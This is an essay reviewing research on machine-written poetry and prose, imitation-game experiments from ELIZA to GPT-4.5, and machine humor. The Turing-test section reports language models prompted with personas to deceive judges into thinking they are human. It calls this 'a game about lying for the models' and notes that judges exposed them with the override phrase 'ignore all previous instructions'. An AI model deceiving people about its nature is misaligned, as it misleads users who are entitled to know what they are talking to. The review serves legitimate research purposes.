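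The quality result matters most, and it is fairly narrow, with a margin of error from about 52% to 63%. The style result is less surprising, because the fine-tuned model had trained on all of an author's books, while the human writers worked from twenty samples and whatever they already knew. The model beat early-career writers who were imitating somebody else. It was not compared with Robinson's own prose, because readers might have recognized it.

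*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports that experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases at first, and AI writing in 62% after fine-tuning. It appears to describe the same experiment as the first paper, with three experts voting on each pair, so it doesn't independently confirm the first paper's results. The figures may differ because a majority vote exaggerates a preference. If each judge chooses the human text 73% of the time, at least two of the three will choose it about 82% of the time.

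It does add interviews with 21 of the writers, who learned only afterwards that they had sometimes preferred a machine's writing. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing. Some came to see the purpose of writing in its process and intention instead of the quality of the result. In the terms used here, they moved to an attribution claim after a machine had done well.

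### Why experts and other readers disagree

*The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) reanalyzed five earlier studies of short fiction, covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and found that preference for machine writing varied widely. Business students chose film synopses by a small language model over those by average writers 57.6% of the time. Literature students chose machine stories 23% of the time. Critics chose GPT-4 over the novelist Patricio Pron 13% of the time, and a panel of professional writers, teachers and agents chose machine stories over stories from *The New Yorker* 2.2% of the time.

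The researchers measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, range of vocabulary and how much the mood changes. For each reader, they trained a small program to predict which of two stories that reader would prefer, and checked which features it relied on. When they sorted the readers by which features predicted their preferences, without using information about who was an expert, two groups emerged. Preferences depended more on readability, vocabulary and sentence structure in the group with most of the lay readers, and more on themes, rhythm and changes of mood in the group with most of the experts.

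This helps to explain the conflicting headlines, but the percentages make the effect of expertise look larger than it is. The lay readers compared machines with ordinary writers, while the critics compared them with Pron and *The New Yorker*. Lay readers might have preferred Pron too. Chakrabarty and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, because both groups read passages from the same pool. Experts chose the prompted machine's prose 27% of the time for quality, and general readers chose it about 57% of the time. The general readers hardly agreed with one another, though, so their choices reflected many separate tastes more than a shared standard that differed from the experts'.

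| Study | Model | Genre | Readers | Selection of machine texts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porter and Machery | ChatGPT 3.5 | English poems after ten poets | 1,634 people, mostly new to poetry | First five per poet | 46.6% correct |
| Marklová and colleagues | GPT-4.5 | Czech stanzas | 126 people, mostly young | None | 45.8% correct |
| Oddi and colleagues | Six models | Japanese haiku | 144 students | Only haiku that kept to the form | 49.3% correct for GPT-5, 67% for LLaMA-2 |
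| Tohar and colleagues | GPT-4 after seven months of coaching | Hebrew free verse | 50 humanities students and graduates | 20 of 30, for variety | 51% correct |
| Park and colleagues | GPT-5.2, with and without guidance | Korean poems | 5 literature students | 40 sampled sets | Out of 80: human 48.8, guided 45.0, unguided 26.2 |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues | Three prompted models | English literary prose | 28 trained writers | One passage per author from each model | Chose AI for quality about 27% of the time |
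| Chakrabarty and colleagues | GPT-4o, fine-tuned on each author | English literary prose | The same writers | Passages for 30 living authors | Chose AI for quality 58% of the time |

Trained readers rejected machine writing when the model had only an ordinary prompt. In each case where machine writing did about as well with them as human writing, people had helped the model by coaching it, advising it on form, or training it on an author's life's work.

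### What readers can tell about the author

In most of the poetry experiments, readers did no better than chance at picking out the human poems. If feeling left a recognizable mark on a poem, they should have done better. A reader's sense that a poem was written from feeling is therefore poor evidence that it was, at least for short texts by good models. This weakens the sign claim for poetry, regardless of the poems' quality.

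Software distinguishes human stories from machine stories better than readers do. *StoryScope* (2026) describes a program that compared human stories with stories by five models, using 304 features of the storytelling. It told the two kinds apart with a score of about 94 out of 100, even after the researchers had edited the stories to change their style. But the program had learned these models' habits from thousands of their stories. The five models told stories in similar ways, while people made more unusual choices. This difference could arise because companies train their models in similar ways. The program might therefore classify a story as human if it came from a model with no feelings but odd training, or classify a person's deeply felt but conventional story as a machine's.

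This sameness is hard to notice in these experiments because most of the readers saw only a few short texts by any one machine. The Korean students read 80 poems by GPT-5.2, but they ranked them set by set and did not judge them as a body of work. Davis read all fifty ChatGPT poems together and noticed that every imitation of Eliot contained the word "city" or "cityscape", which would arouse no suspicion in a single poem. A poet's reputation rests on decades of work, in which the poet responds to earlier poems in later ones, and no blind test has compared a machine's output with such a body of work. Blind tests also have not shown that a machine can write a great poem. It usually takes many readers many years to establish that a poem is great, and they usually know who wrote it.

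### The production claim about sonnets

None of these studies was designed to test sonnets, although ChatGPT 3.5 wrote five that more or less follow Shakespeare's form. Rhyme and meter in English are the easy part for a machine. Davis found that the machine poems lacked an interesting thought, and a sonnet doesn't need one any more than free verse does. So the evidence from free verse and prose probably applies to sonnets too.

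How far the evidence refutes the production claim depends on what counts as a good sonnet. If a good sonnet is one that ordinary readers enjoy and take for a person's, the claim is refuted, on the usual assumption that the models feel nothing, because even ChatGPT 3.5 could write one. If a good sonnet has to satisfy people who study literature, there is less evidence, but it also counts against the claim. Hebrew readers could not pick out the coached model's poems, Korean students ranked the guided poems almost level with human ones, and trained writers slightly preferred the fine-tuned model's prose.

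A defender can say that the feeling came from the people who helped, as some said that the feeling in EMI's music came from Chopin. This is most plausible for the fine-tuned models, each of which learned from one author's books, and much less plausible for Park's five instructions. As with EMI, this defense leaves only the narrower claim that someone must once have felt something, which does not limit what a machine can now write.

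She can also say that she always meant a great sonnet. No experiment has refuted that version of her claim, and a critic can't fairly demand that she accept the verdict of people who rarely read poetry. But most human poets never write a great sonnet either, though they have all the feelings a poet needs. To make her claim a prediction, she would have to choose the judges beforehand and have them decide before learning who wrote the poem.

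## Conversation: imitation-game experiments from ELIZA to language models

Unlike a reader in a blind poetry test, a judge in the imitation game can ask any question and follow up on answers that seem odd. In the form researchers now treat as standard, she exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine. Both try to convince her that they are human, and after five minutes she has to say which one is. The machine passes if judges do no better than guessing, meaning they pick it as the human at least about half the time.

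Turing's 1950 forecast set a lower bar than his criterion, which was whether judges would go wrong as often as they do when a man pretends to be a woman. He predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes, so the machine would have to fool at least three judges in ten. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?* that this figure was separate from the criterion.

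Turing imagined judges who asked for sonnets, sums and chess moves. His sample witness takes about thirty seconds to add 34957 to 70764 and gives an answer that is wrong by 100. He later explained that a machine built for the game would make such mistakes on purpose.

### ELIZA and the people who confided in it

Many people regard ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the early 1960s, as the first chatbot. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), he meant only to build a platform for research into human-machine conversation. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) includes a sample conversation in which someone types, "Well, my boyfriend made me come here," and the program answers, "Your boyfriend made you come here."

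ELIZA looked for a keyword in each sentence and applied a template attached to it. Given "It seems that you hate me", it could use a template that looked for "you" followed later by "me". It threw away everything before "you", kept the words between the two, and built the reply "What makes you think I hate you". It would have done the same with a nonsense verb in place of "hate". If it found no keyword, it made a stock remark or went back to something the user had said earlier. In one sample conversation, the user typed only "Bullies". ELIZA found no keyword, so it asked whether that had anything to do with the boyfriend the user had mentioned earlier, which seems like a perceptive question.

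Weizenbaum made ELIZA imitate a psychotherapist because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing. If you tell a therapist you went for a long boat ride and she says "Tell me about boats", you assume she has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum thought speakers supplied the insight themselves, which kept up their sense that someone was listening.

Weizenbaum hoped that explaining how ELIZA worked would dispel the illusion that it understood people, but it didn't. His secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Hers is the best-known reaction to ELIZA, and IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* takes its title from it. Weizenbaum later wrote that very short exposures to the program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

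The "ELIZA effect" is the tendency to read far more understanding into a computer's words than is there. Hofstadter's example was a cash machine that displays "THANK YOU", which a naive customer might take for gratitude. But people can confide in a program without believing that it understands. Weizenbaum's daughter Miriam thought he had missed this about his secretary, who perhaps just needed an outlet for her feelings. The sociologist Sherry Turkle noticed that many users avoided questions that would make ELIZA talk nonsense because they wanted to keep the illusion going, whereas a judge in the imitation game tries to break it.

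### The Loebner Prize and Eugene Goostman

From 1991, the businessman Hugh Loebner paid for an annual contest in which judges chatted with people and programs and tried to tell them apart. No program ever won the main prize. The contests stopped after 2019 because Loebner had died and the money had run out, according to *The Easy Intelligence Tests That AI Chatbots Fail* (Biever, 2023).

In 2014 the organizers of a separate event in London announced that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed the test, because a third of the judges had taken it for a human. It posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, which excused its poor English and ignorance. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, recalls asking it whether it read *The New Yorker*. It replied that it read so many books that it couldn't remember which. Goostman met the literal terms of Turing's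 forecast fourteen years late, but this mainly shows how low the bar was, since most of the program's replies were canned.

### Jones and Bergen's experiment

In March 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, announced much stronger results, later published as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). They preregistered the experiment, filing their hypotheses before collecting any data. They ran it first with 126 psychology students and then with 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played four games as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge saw both conversations side by side and typically exchanged eight messages with each witness.

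The table shows how often judges chose the machine as the human.

| Machine | Students | Prolific workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with the same persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without it | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without it | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A score near 50% could also mean that the judges weren't trying, which is why Jones and Bergen included ELIZA. Judges correctly identified it as the machine 77% of the time, so they were paying some attention. A few of those who took ELIZA for the human explained that it was too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

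Judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real person far more often than chance would predict. As with ChatGPT's poems, they noticed a difference but misinterpreted it. They could only compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines talk, and GPT-4.5 matched their idea of a person better than most of the human witnesses did. The human witnesses had no coaching, and might have done better with instructions to act more human.

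### Why the persona mattered

Both versions of the prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the judge it was human. The persona prompt also told it to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without the persona instructions, GPT-4.5 won about half as often. Chatbots normally write like helpful, well-informed assistants, and judges know that style. One of the most reliable reasons for judging a witness human was that it didn't know something an AI would know.

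A critic could therefore say that the model passed by a trick. Jones and Bergen reply that tricks alone can't beat a real person in a direct comparison. Their reply is only partly convincing, because slang may decide between two witnesses who both converse well. But slang can't supply a sensible answer to an unanticipated question. GPT-4.5's persona mostly hid how much the model knew, rather than excusing bad answers as Goostman's did.

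Few judges asked the kind of question Turing expected. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, emotions, humor or experiences in 50%, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often cited the witness's writing style (27%) or the flow of the conversation (23%) to justify their verdicts.

Asking about human experiences was one of the least effective strategies. Jones and Bergen suggest that the models could answer such questions easily because their training text is full of descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. Judges did best when they typed something bizarre or tried a command such as "ignore all previous instructions". Strategies weren't assigned at random, so the people who used these may simply have been better judges. Still, if only a feeling being could talk convincingly about feelings, questions about feelings should have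 been among the best ways to expose a machine, so these results count against that production claim.

### Longer games and better-informed judges

Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen ran the game again with 205 new participants and required each game to last fifteen minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so the researchers used GPT-5 with the same persona. Judges picked GPT-5 over the real person as the human in 59% of its games, LLaMa-3.1 in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. The extra time helped judges identify ELIZA but not the language models.

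In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected a language model to fail the imitation game in Finland, because models are trained on much less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. They also asked ChatGPT 5.2 to write its own persona prompt, so that its success could not be credited to a researcher's skill at writing prompts. The games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. That is close to guessing, though with so few games the judges' true accuracy could be from about 35% to 68%. The model also had an advantage, because the software gave it the length of the human's answer.

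The Finnish judges went wrong mainly by taking colloquial language as a sign that a witness was human. One judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. One witness suggested taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18. The other said not to stress so much about what people think, left out a comma and used a casual form of a verb. The judge picked the second as human because of the missing comma and the casual verb, but it was the machine. Judges gave colloquial language as a reason for choosing a witness as human 23 times and were right twice.

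They did slightly better when they looked for signs of a personal self, such as memories, tastes and emotions. Segersven and Henttonen also mention a 2025 test among rock climbers, in which a language model knew the slang and the facts but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. This is the best evidence here for the view that experience shows in conversation. But a person who has never climbed might fail in the same way, so the climbers may have noticed the model's lack of climbing experience rather than an absence of feeling.

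Friends should be harder to fool than strangers. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system that imitated a real person, using ten years of that person's messages. Twenty friends and colleagues each chatted for up to ten minutes with the system and the real person, and 13 picked the real one, which could easily be luck. In ten other rounds, judges chose between the system and a friend imitating the same person, and they picked the system in seven. The rules made the imitation easier because judges had to discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and couldn't ask about shared memories, which is how most people would check that they were talking to a friend.

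People are better at telling machines from humans in speech than in text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), judges of spoken dialogue were right 73% of the time, perhaps because the sound of a voice can reveal a machine. Turing had insisted on typed answers to exclude this kind of clue.

None of these experiments gave trained judges several hours to expose the machine. A 2002 bet between Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor comes closer, requiring three judges to interview a computer and three people for two hours each. Kapor bet that no machine would pass by 2029, partly because he thought that human intelligence depends on having a body and emotions. The bet makes his position one of the few production claims with a deadline and an agreed test. Traders in Manifold's prediction market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* have given Kurzweil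 a 60% chance.

### Block's giant table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argued that a machine could pass even a strict test without any intelligence. An hour of typing allows only a finite number of conversations, and Block imagined programmers writing out all those in which the machine's replies make sense. After each message from the judge, the machine finds a conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. Its replies would always be sensible, but Block said it would have the intelligence of a toaster, and that all the intelligence it showed would be the programmers'.

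The usual reply is that nobody could build this machine. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, a typical judge sent each witness about four messages. If a judge had only a million sensible things to type at each turn, which is a low figure for messages of up to 300 characters, a table covering every run of four messages would need 10²⁴ entries. In the fifteen-minute games, a typical judge sent about eleven messages, so the table would need 10⁶⁶ entries, far more than the number of atoms in the solar system. LLaMa-3.1, by comparison, has about 4 × 10¹¹ adjustable numbers.

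Block knew that the table was impossible in practice, but he needed only a conceivable counterexample to the idea that intelligence just is the ability to converse sensibly. His argument shows that it matters how a machine produces its answers, but not that good conversation is poor evidence of intelligence, because the one machine that would undermine that evidence can't be built.

Even if a language model is Block's table in compressed form, as a critic might say, compressing the table that far requires finding patterns that hold across huge numbers of conversations and applying them to new ones. This is much of what people mean by intelligence, though it leaves open whether the model feels anything.

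### Conversation outside the game

Descartes asked whether a machine could reply sensibly to anything said to it. The imitation game is a poor test of this ability, because most judges make small talk and a machine can lose by answering too well. Nonsensical answers were probably not the reason judges rejected GPT-4.5 when it played without its persona.

Ordinary use comes much closer to what Descartes had in mind. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport (2026) observes that people talk to language models every day for answers, advice and even company. Someone might ask a chatbot to explain a clause in a lease, suggest a fix for a split sauce, and then help word an apology to a sister. The chatbot doesn't pretend to be human, so slang and a persona don't help it, and people come back because its replies fit what they said.

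Rapaport adds that these answers are not trustworthy, and chatbots do sometimes state falsehoods confidently. But Descartes required only that replies be sensible, and he set the standard at what the dullest people can manage. The bizarre messages that helped Jones and Bergen's judges may point to a real gap, but it is narrow compared with what chatbots handle well.

### How commentators received the result

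The philosopher Daniel Dennett, one of the test's strongest defenders, argued in the 1980s that a machine that could reliably pass it would be a thinker in every sense that matters, provided that the judges asked hard questions. He died in 2024, before the result. Rapaport uses Dennett's 2023 distinction between "friendly conversation" and "aggressive probing", and thinks language models pass the first kind of test but not the second. By that standard, most of the San Diego games were too friendly to settle the matter. Dennett had set the condition of hard questions about forty years earlier, so it wasn't invented to dismiss the result.

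Others accepted the result as an answer to Turing's question. Conffab's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) reprints an essay that cites the 2025 result and concludes that the answer "looks like 'yes'". Gonçalves had already argued in *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) that language models passed the test because they learn from experience and can seem human to ordinary people in conversation.

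Marcus called the test a measure of human gullibility and said that a trained judge with hours to spare would not be fooled. He had made much the same complaint about Goostman in 2014, when he also proposed a harder test of comprehension, so he had not raised his standard in response to the new result. He quotes Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford, who wrote in 1995 that passing the Turing test was "not a sensible goal" for AI. But he overstates the result when he writes that ChatGPT without a persona lost to ELIZA. Judges chose GPT-4o in 27 of 125 games and ELIZA in 31 of 133, which is effectively a tie, and the newer GPT-4.5, also without a persona, did better than either.

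Jones and Bergen suggest that the game measures how human a witness seems, and they don't claim to have shown that the models are intelligent. In 1950 a lack of intelligence was the most obvious way to tell a machine from a person, but computers are now so good at sums and chess that judges look for personality instead. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human than Real Humans*, Jones calls the test "a game about lying for the models" and says that people should be less confident that a stranger online is human.

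## Humor: theories that it needs feeling, and tests of machine jokes

Turing's list of things that people said no machine could do included having a sense of humor. The phrase covers making jokes, judging which ones are good, explaining why they work and being amused by them. These abilities often go together, although many people who laugh easily can't write a joke. A machine might have any one of them without the others, and only being amused is by definition a feeling, so it matters which ability a theory is about.

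### Mirth as a reward for catching a mistake

*Inside Jokes* (Hurley, Dennett and Adams, 2011) proposes a detailed theory that ties humor to feeling. People constantly guess what is coming next, often from very little evidence, and an unnoticed wrong guess can become a lasting false belief. Checking for such mistakes takes effort, so evolution made it pleasant. In this theory, mirth, the feeling of finding something funny, is the brain's reward for catching a false assumption.

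In an old joke, two fish are in a tank, and one tells the other, "You man the guns, I'll drive." *Inside "Inside Jokes"* (Greengross and Mankoff, 2012) lists the theory's conditions for mirth. The listener must be relying on an assumption that she accepted as true without noticing, here that the tank is an aquarium. She must then discover that it is false, and the discovery must not upset her much. Someone who comes home to a burned-down house also discovers that an assumption was false, but she is too distressed to laugh.

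In this theory, the feeling motivates error checking. Dennett said that "the only way it gets done is if it's fun," according to Tufts Now's *Everyone's a Comedian* (2012). Amir (2025), in *In Memoriam*, quotes him as saying that the project had changed his view of emotion, which he now considered "the control system of cognition". Marvin Minsky had earlier argued in *Humor and Censorship*, part of his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, that humor helps people learn which thoughts to suppress.

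Greengross and Mankoff raise cases that the theory has trouble explaining. A crossword solver who reads the clue "Pop star" thinks of singers, then sees that the answer is "nova". She has caught a false assumption, but she says "aha" and doesn't laugh. Other people laugh at *Seinfeld* episodes they have seen many times, when they have no false assumption left to catch. So catching a mistake seems to be neither necessary nor sufficient for mirth. Still, the reviewers think the theory explains jokes with a set-up and a punchline very well, and researchers often ask machines for jokes of this kind.

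The last chapter of *Inside Jokes* ends by asking whether people could make a robot with a sense of humor. *Computers Learning Humor Is No Joke* (Winters, 2021) summarizes the book's view that a machine would need the functional equivalents of human thought, senses, expectations and worldview to appreciate humor, and would otherwise have to rely on shortcuts that often go wrong. The word "functional" is important because Dennett argued for decades that a feeling is nothing more than what it does, so on his view a robot with the right machinery would be amused.

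The theory is about being amused, and it doesn't imply that a joke writer has to be amused. To write the joke about the fish, someone only has to foresee that listeners will picture an aquarium. But people can also test a joke by seeing whether it makes them laugh, and a writer who felt no mirth would need some other way to tell which jokes are good. If the theory is right, one might expect machines to have more trouble judging jokes than making them.

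### Worldviews and general intelligence

In *Laughing with machines*, Hietalahti (2021) argues that humor requires more than mirth and comes from the human situation in the world. People know enough to have firm expectations, but not enough for them always to come true, whereas an all-knowing being would hardly ever be surprised. In his view, a machine with a humanlike sense of humor would need a worldview, self-consciousness, and the ability to reflect on and criticize itself. It would also have to be able to lose control, as people do when they laugh.

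Hietalahti accepts that machines can tell jokes and is open to the idea that they could write funnier ones than people do, but he denies that this would give them a sense of humor. He published this attribution claim the year before ChatGPT came out. The linguist Victor Raskin, whom he discusses, had been saying since at least the 1990s that machines don't understand humor even when they produce it. So neither of them adopted this standard in response to chatbots becoming funny.

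Other researchers called humor "AI-complete", meaning at least as hard as building general intelligence, because a joke can depend on almost anything people know, from the sound of a word to what wives say about husbands. This is a claim about intelligence rather than feeling, and it concerns humor as a whole, so a program that writes one kind of pun doesn't refute it. The claim has held up fairly well, since general language models turned out to be much more versatile joke writers than earlier special-purpose programs.

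The linguist Kiki Hempelmann told Borenstein, of the Associated Press, that AI "will never get jokes like humans do", because machines have no need for humor and miss the context. People can test whether a machine misses the context by giving it jokes that depend on context. Such tests wouldn't show whether it needs humor, because a machine could get every joke right without needing any of them. In a lecture, Wilks (2021) read out GPT-3 output stating that AI programs lack consciousness and will never have a sense of humor, a claim that probably came from people.

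Center for the Digital Future's *Will AIs ever laugh?* suggests laughter as a test of whether an AI has become self-aware. It argues that jokes work by surprise, so an AI that laughed must have had expectations. But a laugh is easy to fake. Hietalahti mentions a robot doll, My Real Baby, that could laugh with perfect timing when someone pulled a silly face at it. Expectations aren't a good sign of self-awareness either, because every language model has them in the sense that it assigns probabilities to possible next words, and a punchline can be a word with a low probability.

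### Riddles from word lists

In the early 1990s Kim Binsted and Graeme Ritchie wrote JAPE, the Joke Analysis and Production Engine, which made punning riddles for children. One was "What's green and bounces?" "A spring cabbage." Winters explains the template behind it, which a person had written. The answer is a familiar two-word phrase whose first word has a second meaning. The question gives one fact about the whole phrase (a spring cabbage is green) and one fact about the second meaning of the first word (a metal spring bounces). JAPE searched its word lists for words that fitted every slot.

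Digital Trends gives another example, in which a strange market is "a bizarre bazaar". Children rated the riddles that were easiest to understand about as funny as published jokes. Binsted and Ritchie judged the results "recognizably jokes" (quoted in Geary, 2018, *So a Computer Walks Into a Bar*), but they thought some were not very good, and JAPE had no way of telling which.

Hardly anyone thinks the riddle-writing program JAPE felt anything. In the 1990s it was therefore a counterexample, at least for children's riddles, to the claim that only a being with feelings can make a joke that amuses somebody. The obvious defense of the claim is that JAPE's creators, Binsted and Ritchie, understood the humor and put what they knew into the template.

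Later programs did worse in comparisons with human jokes. One filled in lines such as "I like my coffee like I like my war: cold." Raters found its lines funny 16% of the time, compared with 33% for lines by people. In 2020, readers found 9.4% of one system's satirical headlines funny, compared with 38.4% of headlines from *The Onion*, an American satirical newspaper. Raters considered another program's conversational replies to be jokes 46% of the time, compared with 70% for human replies (Toplyn, 2022).

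Toplyn's program followed methods devised by an expert comedy writer. Professional joke writers often follow procedures too. Hietalahti describes one in which the writer takes two subjects that don't belong together, such as artificial intelligence and Neanderthals, lists everything each brings to mind, and looks for odd combinations across the two lists. A program can follow these steps as well as a person can, but choosing the best combination is harder.

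### ChatGPT against the public and *The Onion*

In 2023 Sophie Jentzsch and Kristian Kersting asked ChatGPT 3.5 for a joke 1,008 times. More than 90% of the answers were variations on the same 25 jokes, according to Popular Science's *ChatGPT is, scientifically speaking, not funny*. When the model departed from these, it sometimes produced nonsense in the form of a joke. In one case it asked why a man put his money in the blender and answered that he wanted to make time fly, apparently mixing up two jokes.

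This shows that the model had a small repertoire of jokes, but it isn't much of a test of whether the model could write new ones, since a person asked for a joke will probably also repeat one they have heard. Drew Gorenz and Norbert Schwarz of the University of Southern California tested ChatGPT 3.5 and 105 people on tasks that called for new material. They had to make up funny meanings for familiar acronyms, complete phrases such as "A lesser known room in the White House", and describe a friend's terrible singing. Each person wrote nine jokes, and ChatGPT wrote 20 for each of the same nine prompts, or 180 in all.

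Other people then rated the jokes without knowing who had written them. *Think you're funny?* (Gersema, 2024) reports that nearly 70% of the raters scored ChatGPT's jokes higher than the human ones, a little over 25% preferred the human jokes, and about 5% rated them equally. Because the 70% is a share of raters, it doesn't show whether they found ChatGPT's jokes slightly funnier or much funnier.

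In a second experiment, Gorenz and Schwarz gave ChatGPT headlines from *The Onion* and asked for new ones in the same style. Two hundred people rated both sets, again without knowing the source, and found them equally funny. Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to comparing a machine with professionals. The task suited ChatGPT, because it had the originals to imitate and satirical headlines have a fairly fixed form. Professional comedy writers might also have noticed differences that these raters missed, as trained writers did with literary prose.

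Gorenz, an amateur stand-up comedian, told Gersema that the results are evidence that a teller can produce a very good joke without being able to enjoy one. This conclusion depends on the usual assumption that ChatGPT feels nothing. The results are also stronger evidence than JAPE's, because nobody wrote templates for ChatGPT's jokes. A defender of the view that humor needs feeling can still say that the amusement came from the people whose jokes the model learned from, but as with EMI's music, this supports only a narrower claim.

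### Why Japanese contestants did better

Sakabe, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor*, tested newer models and got less favorable results. They used oogiri, a Japanese comedy game in which players give funny answers to a topic. For "A taxi driver who has awakened", one answer had the driver offer to make the traffic jam "disappear". The researchers took 200 topics from two websites where people compete at the game and vote on one another's answers. Three models also answered every topic. Native Japanese speakers then rated the answers from 0 to 4 on overall funniness and five other qualities, including what the researchers called empathy.

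| Answer | Funniness | Empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Human, most votes | 2.56 | 2.62 |
| Human, average votes | 1.91 | 2.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.80 | 2.05 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.62 | 1.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.50 | 1.83 |
| Human, fewest votes | 1.23 | 1.51 |
| GPT-4.1, asked for a serious answer | 0.98 | 2.02 |

The models scored between the least popular human answers and the average ones. They fell further behind the most popular answers on empathy than on novelty, clarity, relevance or intelligence. The empathy score measured how relatable an answer was, meaning how well raters could picture the situation and the feelings in it. GPT-4.1's serious answers scored higher on empathy than its funny ones. The model presumably had the same feelings, or lack of them, in both cases, so something other than a lack of feelings must explain the low score for its jokes.

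These results conflict with Gorenz and Schwarz's less than they seem to, because the two studies compared the models with very different people. The Americans were ordinary people whom researchers had asked to be funny. The Japanese players entered joke contests for fun, and the winning answer to each topic had beaten at least nine others, or at least 99 on one of the websites. The models got one attempt per topic. The two studies suggest that a typical joke by a language model was funnier than a typical joke by a member of the public, slightly less funny than one by a keen amateur, and much less funny than the best of a large batch. This ranking is only approximate, because the languages, tasks and models also differed.

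Loakman, Thorne and Lin (2025), in *Who's Laughing Now?*, surveyed the research and concluded that the best models still fell short of people, though they found little work on anything but puns. One weakness they describe is the "lazy pun", which uses both meanings of a word openly, as in "The sailor's pay was docked after he struggled to dock on time." The listener has nothing to work out, and so no false assumption to catch. Models also did worse at puns on words that sound alike but are spelled differently, probably because they learn from text and have to infer how words sound.

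Loakman and colleagues give a more general reason for the difficulty. Engineers train language models to predict likely text, while a joke has to be surprising. This is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because in a book of jokes the most likely text after a set-up is a punchline, even if it surprises a reader who expected ordinary conversation. The training does help to explain ChatGPT's 25 jokes, because the most likely jokes are the well-known ones.

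### Explaining jokes and judging them

Speaking about Google's language model PaLM in 2025, Geoffrey Hinton said that if a system "can say why a joke's funny, it really does understand". Loakman and colleagues think explaining jokes is a better test than spotting them, since a program is very unlikely to produce a coherent explanation by luck. One early program distinguished one-line jokes from news text with 97% accuracy, but it may have relied largely on words such as "mother-in-law".

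A model can also repeat an explanation from its training data. Jentzsch and Kersting found that ChatGPT 3.5 could explain the joke about why the chicken crossed the road. They then tried a version in which the chicken crossed the playground to get to the other slide. ChatGPT's explanation picked out the word "slide" but described the joke as being about playground slides and sliding in baseball, missing the reference to the original joke. Current chatbots explain this version correctly, and can usually explain a pun that the user has just made up. This is good evidence of understanding, if understanding is measured by performance, but not of the feeling of getting a joke.

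Models do less well at picking the funniest joke from a set. In the party game Cards Against Humanity, players complete a sentence with whichever of their cards seems funniest, and the cards are often obscene. In *Cards Against LLMs*, Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026) took 4,947 rounds from an online version, in which a person had chosen one card out of ten, and gave the same choices to five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models picked the same card as the person between 13% and 18% of the time, compared with 10% for random picking and 19% for choosing the card that was most popular with players in general.

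The low score is hard to interpret because people also disagree about what is funny. Only one person's choice was available for each round, so Fettach and colleagues could not measure how often two people would have agreed. Human disagreement explains other results less well. DeepSeek's model favored whichever card came third and Grok whichever came last, though a card's position has nothing to do with humor. Four of the models chose cards about bodies and bodily functions 31% to 40% of the time, compared with 21% for people. The models also agreed with one another in 21% to 45% of rounds, much more often than they agreed with the human players.

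The models' shared taste is a problem for benchmarks that use models as judges. In *HumorRank*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) had nine models write jokes from the same prompts and asked two other models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, which joke in each pair was funnier. The two judges' rankings put 34 of the 36 possible pairs of contestants in the same order. This agreement is less reassuring if models tend to like the same jokes for reasons that people don't share. Ajayi and Mitra found that no model judged humor reliably by default and that some favored jokes by related models, so they rejected the judges with these faults and checked the results against human raters. But the ranking compares models only with one another, so it can't show whether the winner is as funny as a person.

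A second benchmark result needs even more caution. In *HumorGen*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) trained a small model on jokes that larger models had written in six comic personas, such as a cynic and an absurdist. It came third out of 15 models, ahead of the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, Llama 3.3 had selected the small model's training jokes and was also the main judge, so the small model may have partly learned to write jokes that Llama rates highly. A second model judge gave a similar ranking, and human raters checked 60 pairs, which is a small number for a claim about what people find funny.

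If models lack the mirth that people use to test their jokes, *Inside Jokes* roughly predicts that they will have difficulty judging them. But there are other explanations. Sakabe and colleagues found that models gave most weight to novelty when they rated oogiri answers, whereas people gave most weight to how relatable an answer was. More training on human ratings might correct this without adding any feeling. Until someone corrects it, poor judgment will also limit how well models write jokes, because comedians throw away most of their jokes, and a model that judges jokes poorly will often keep the wrong ones.

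### Whether anything amuses a machine

None of these experiments tests whether a model feels amusement. A model could write, rank and explain jokes perfectly and still find nothing funny. If it types "haha", it is doing what people do in its training text, so this is very weak evidence that it is amused.

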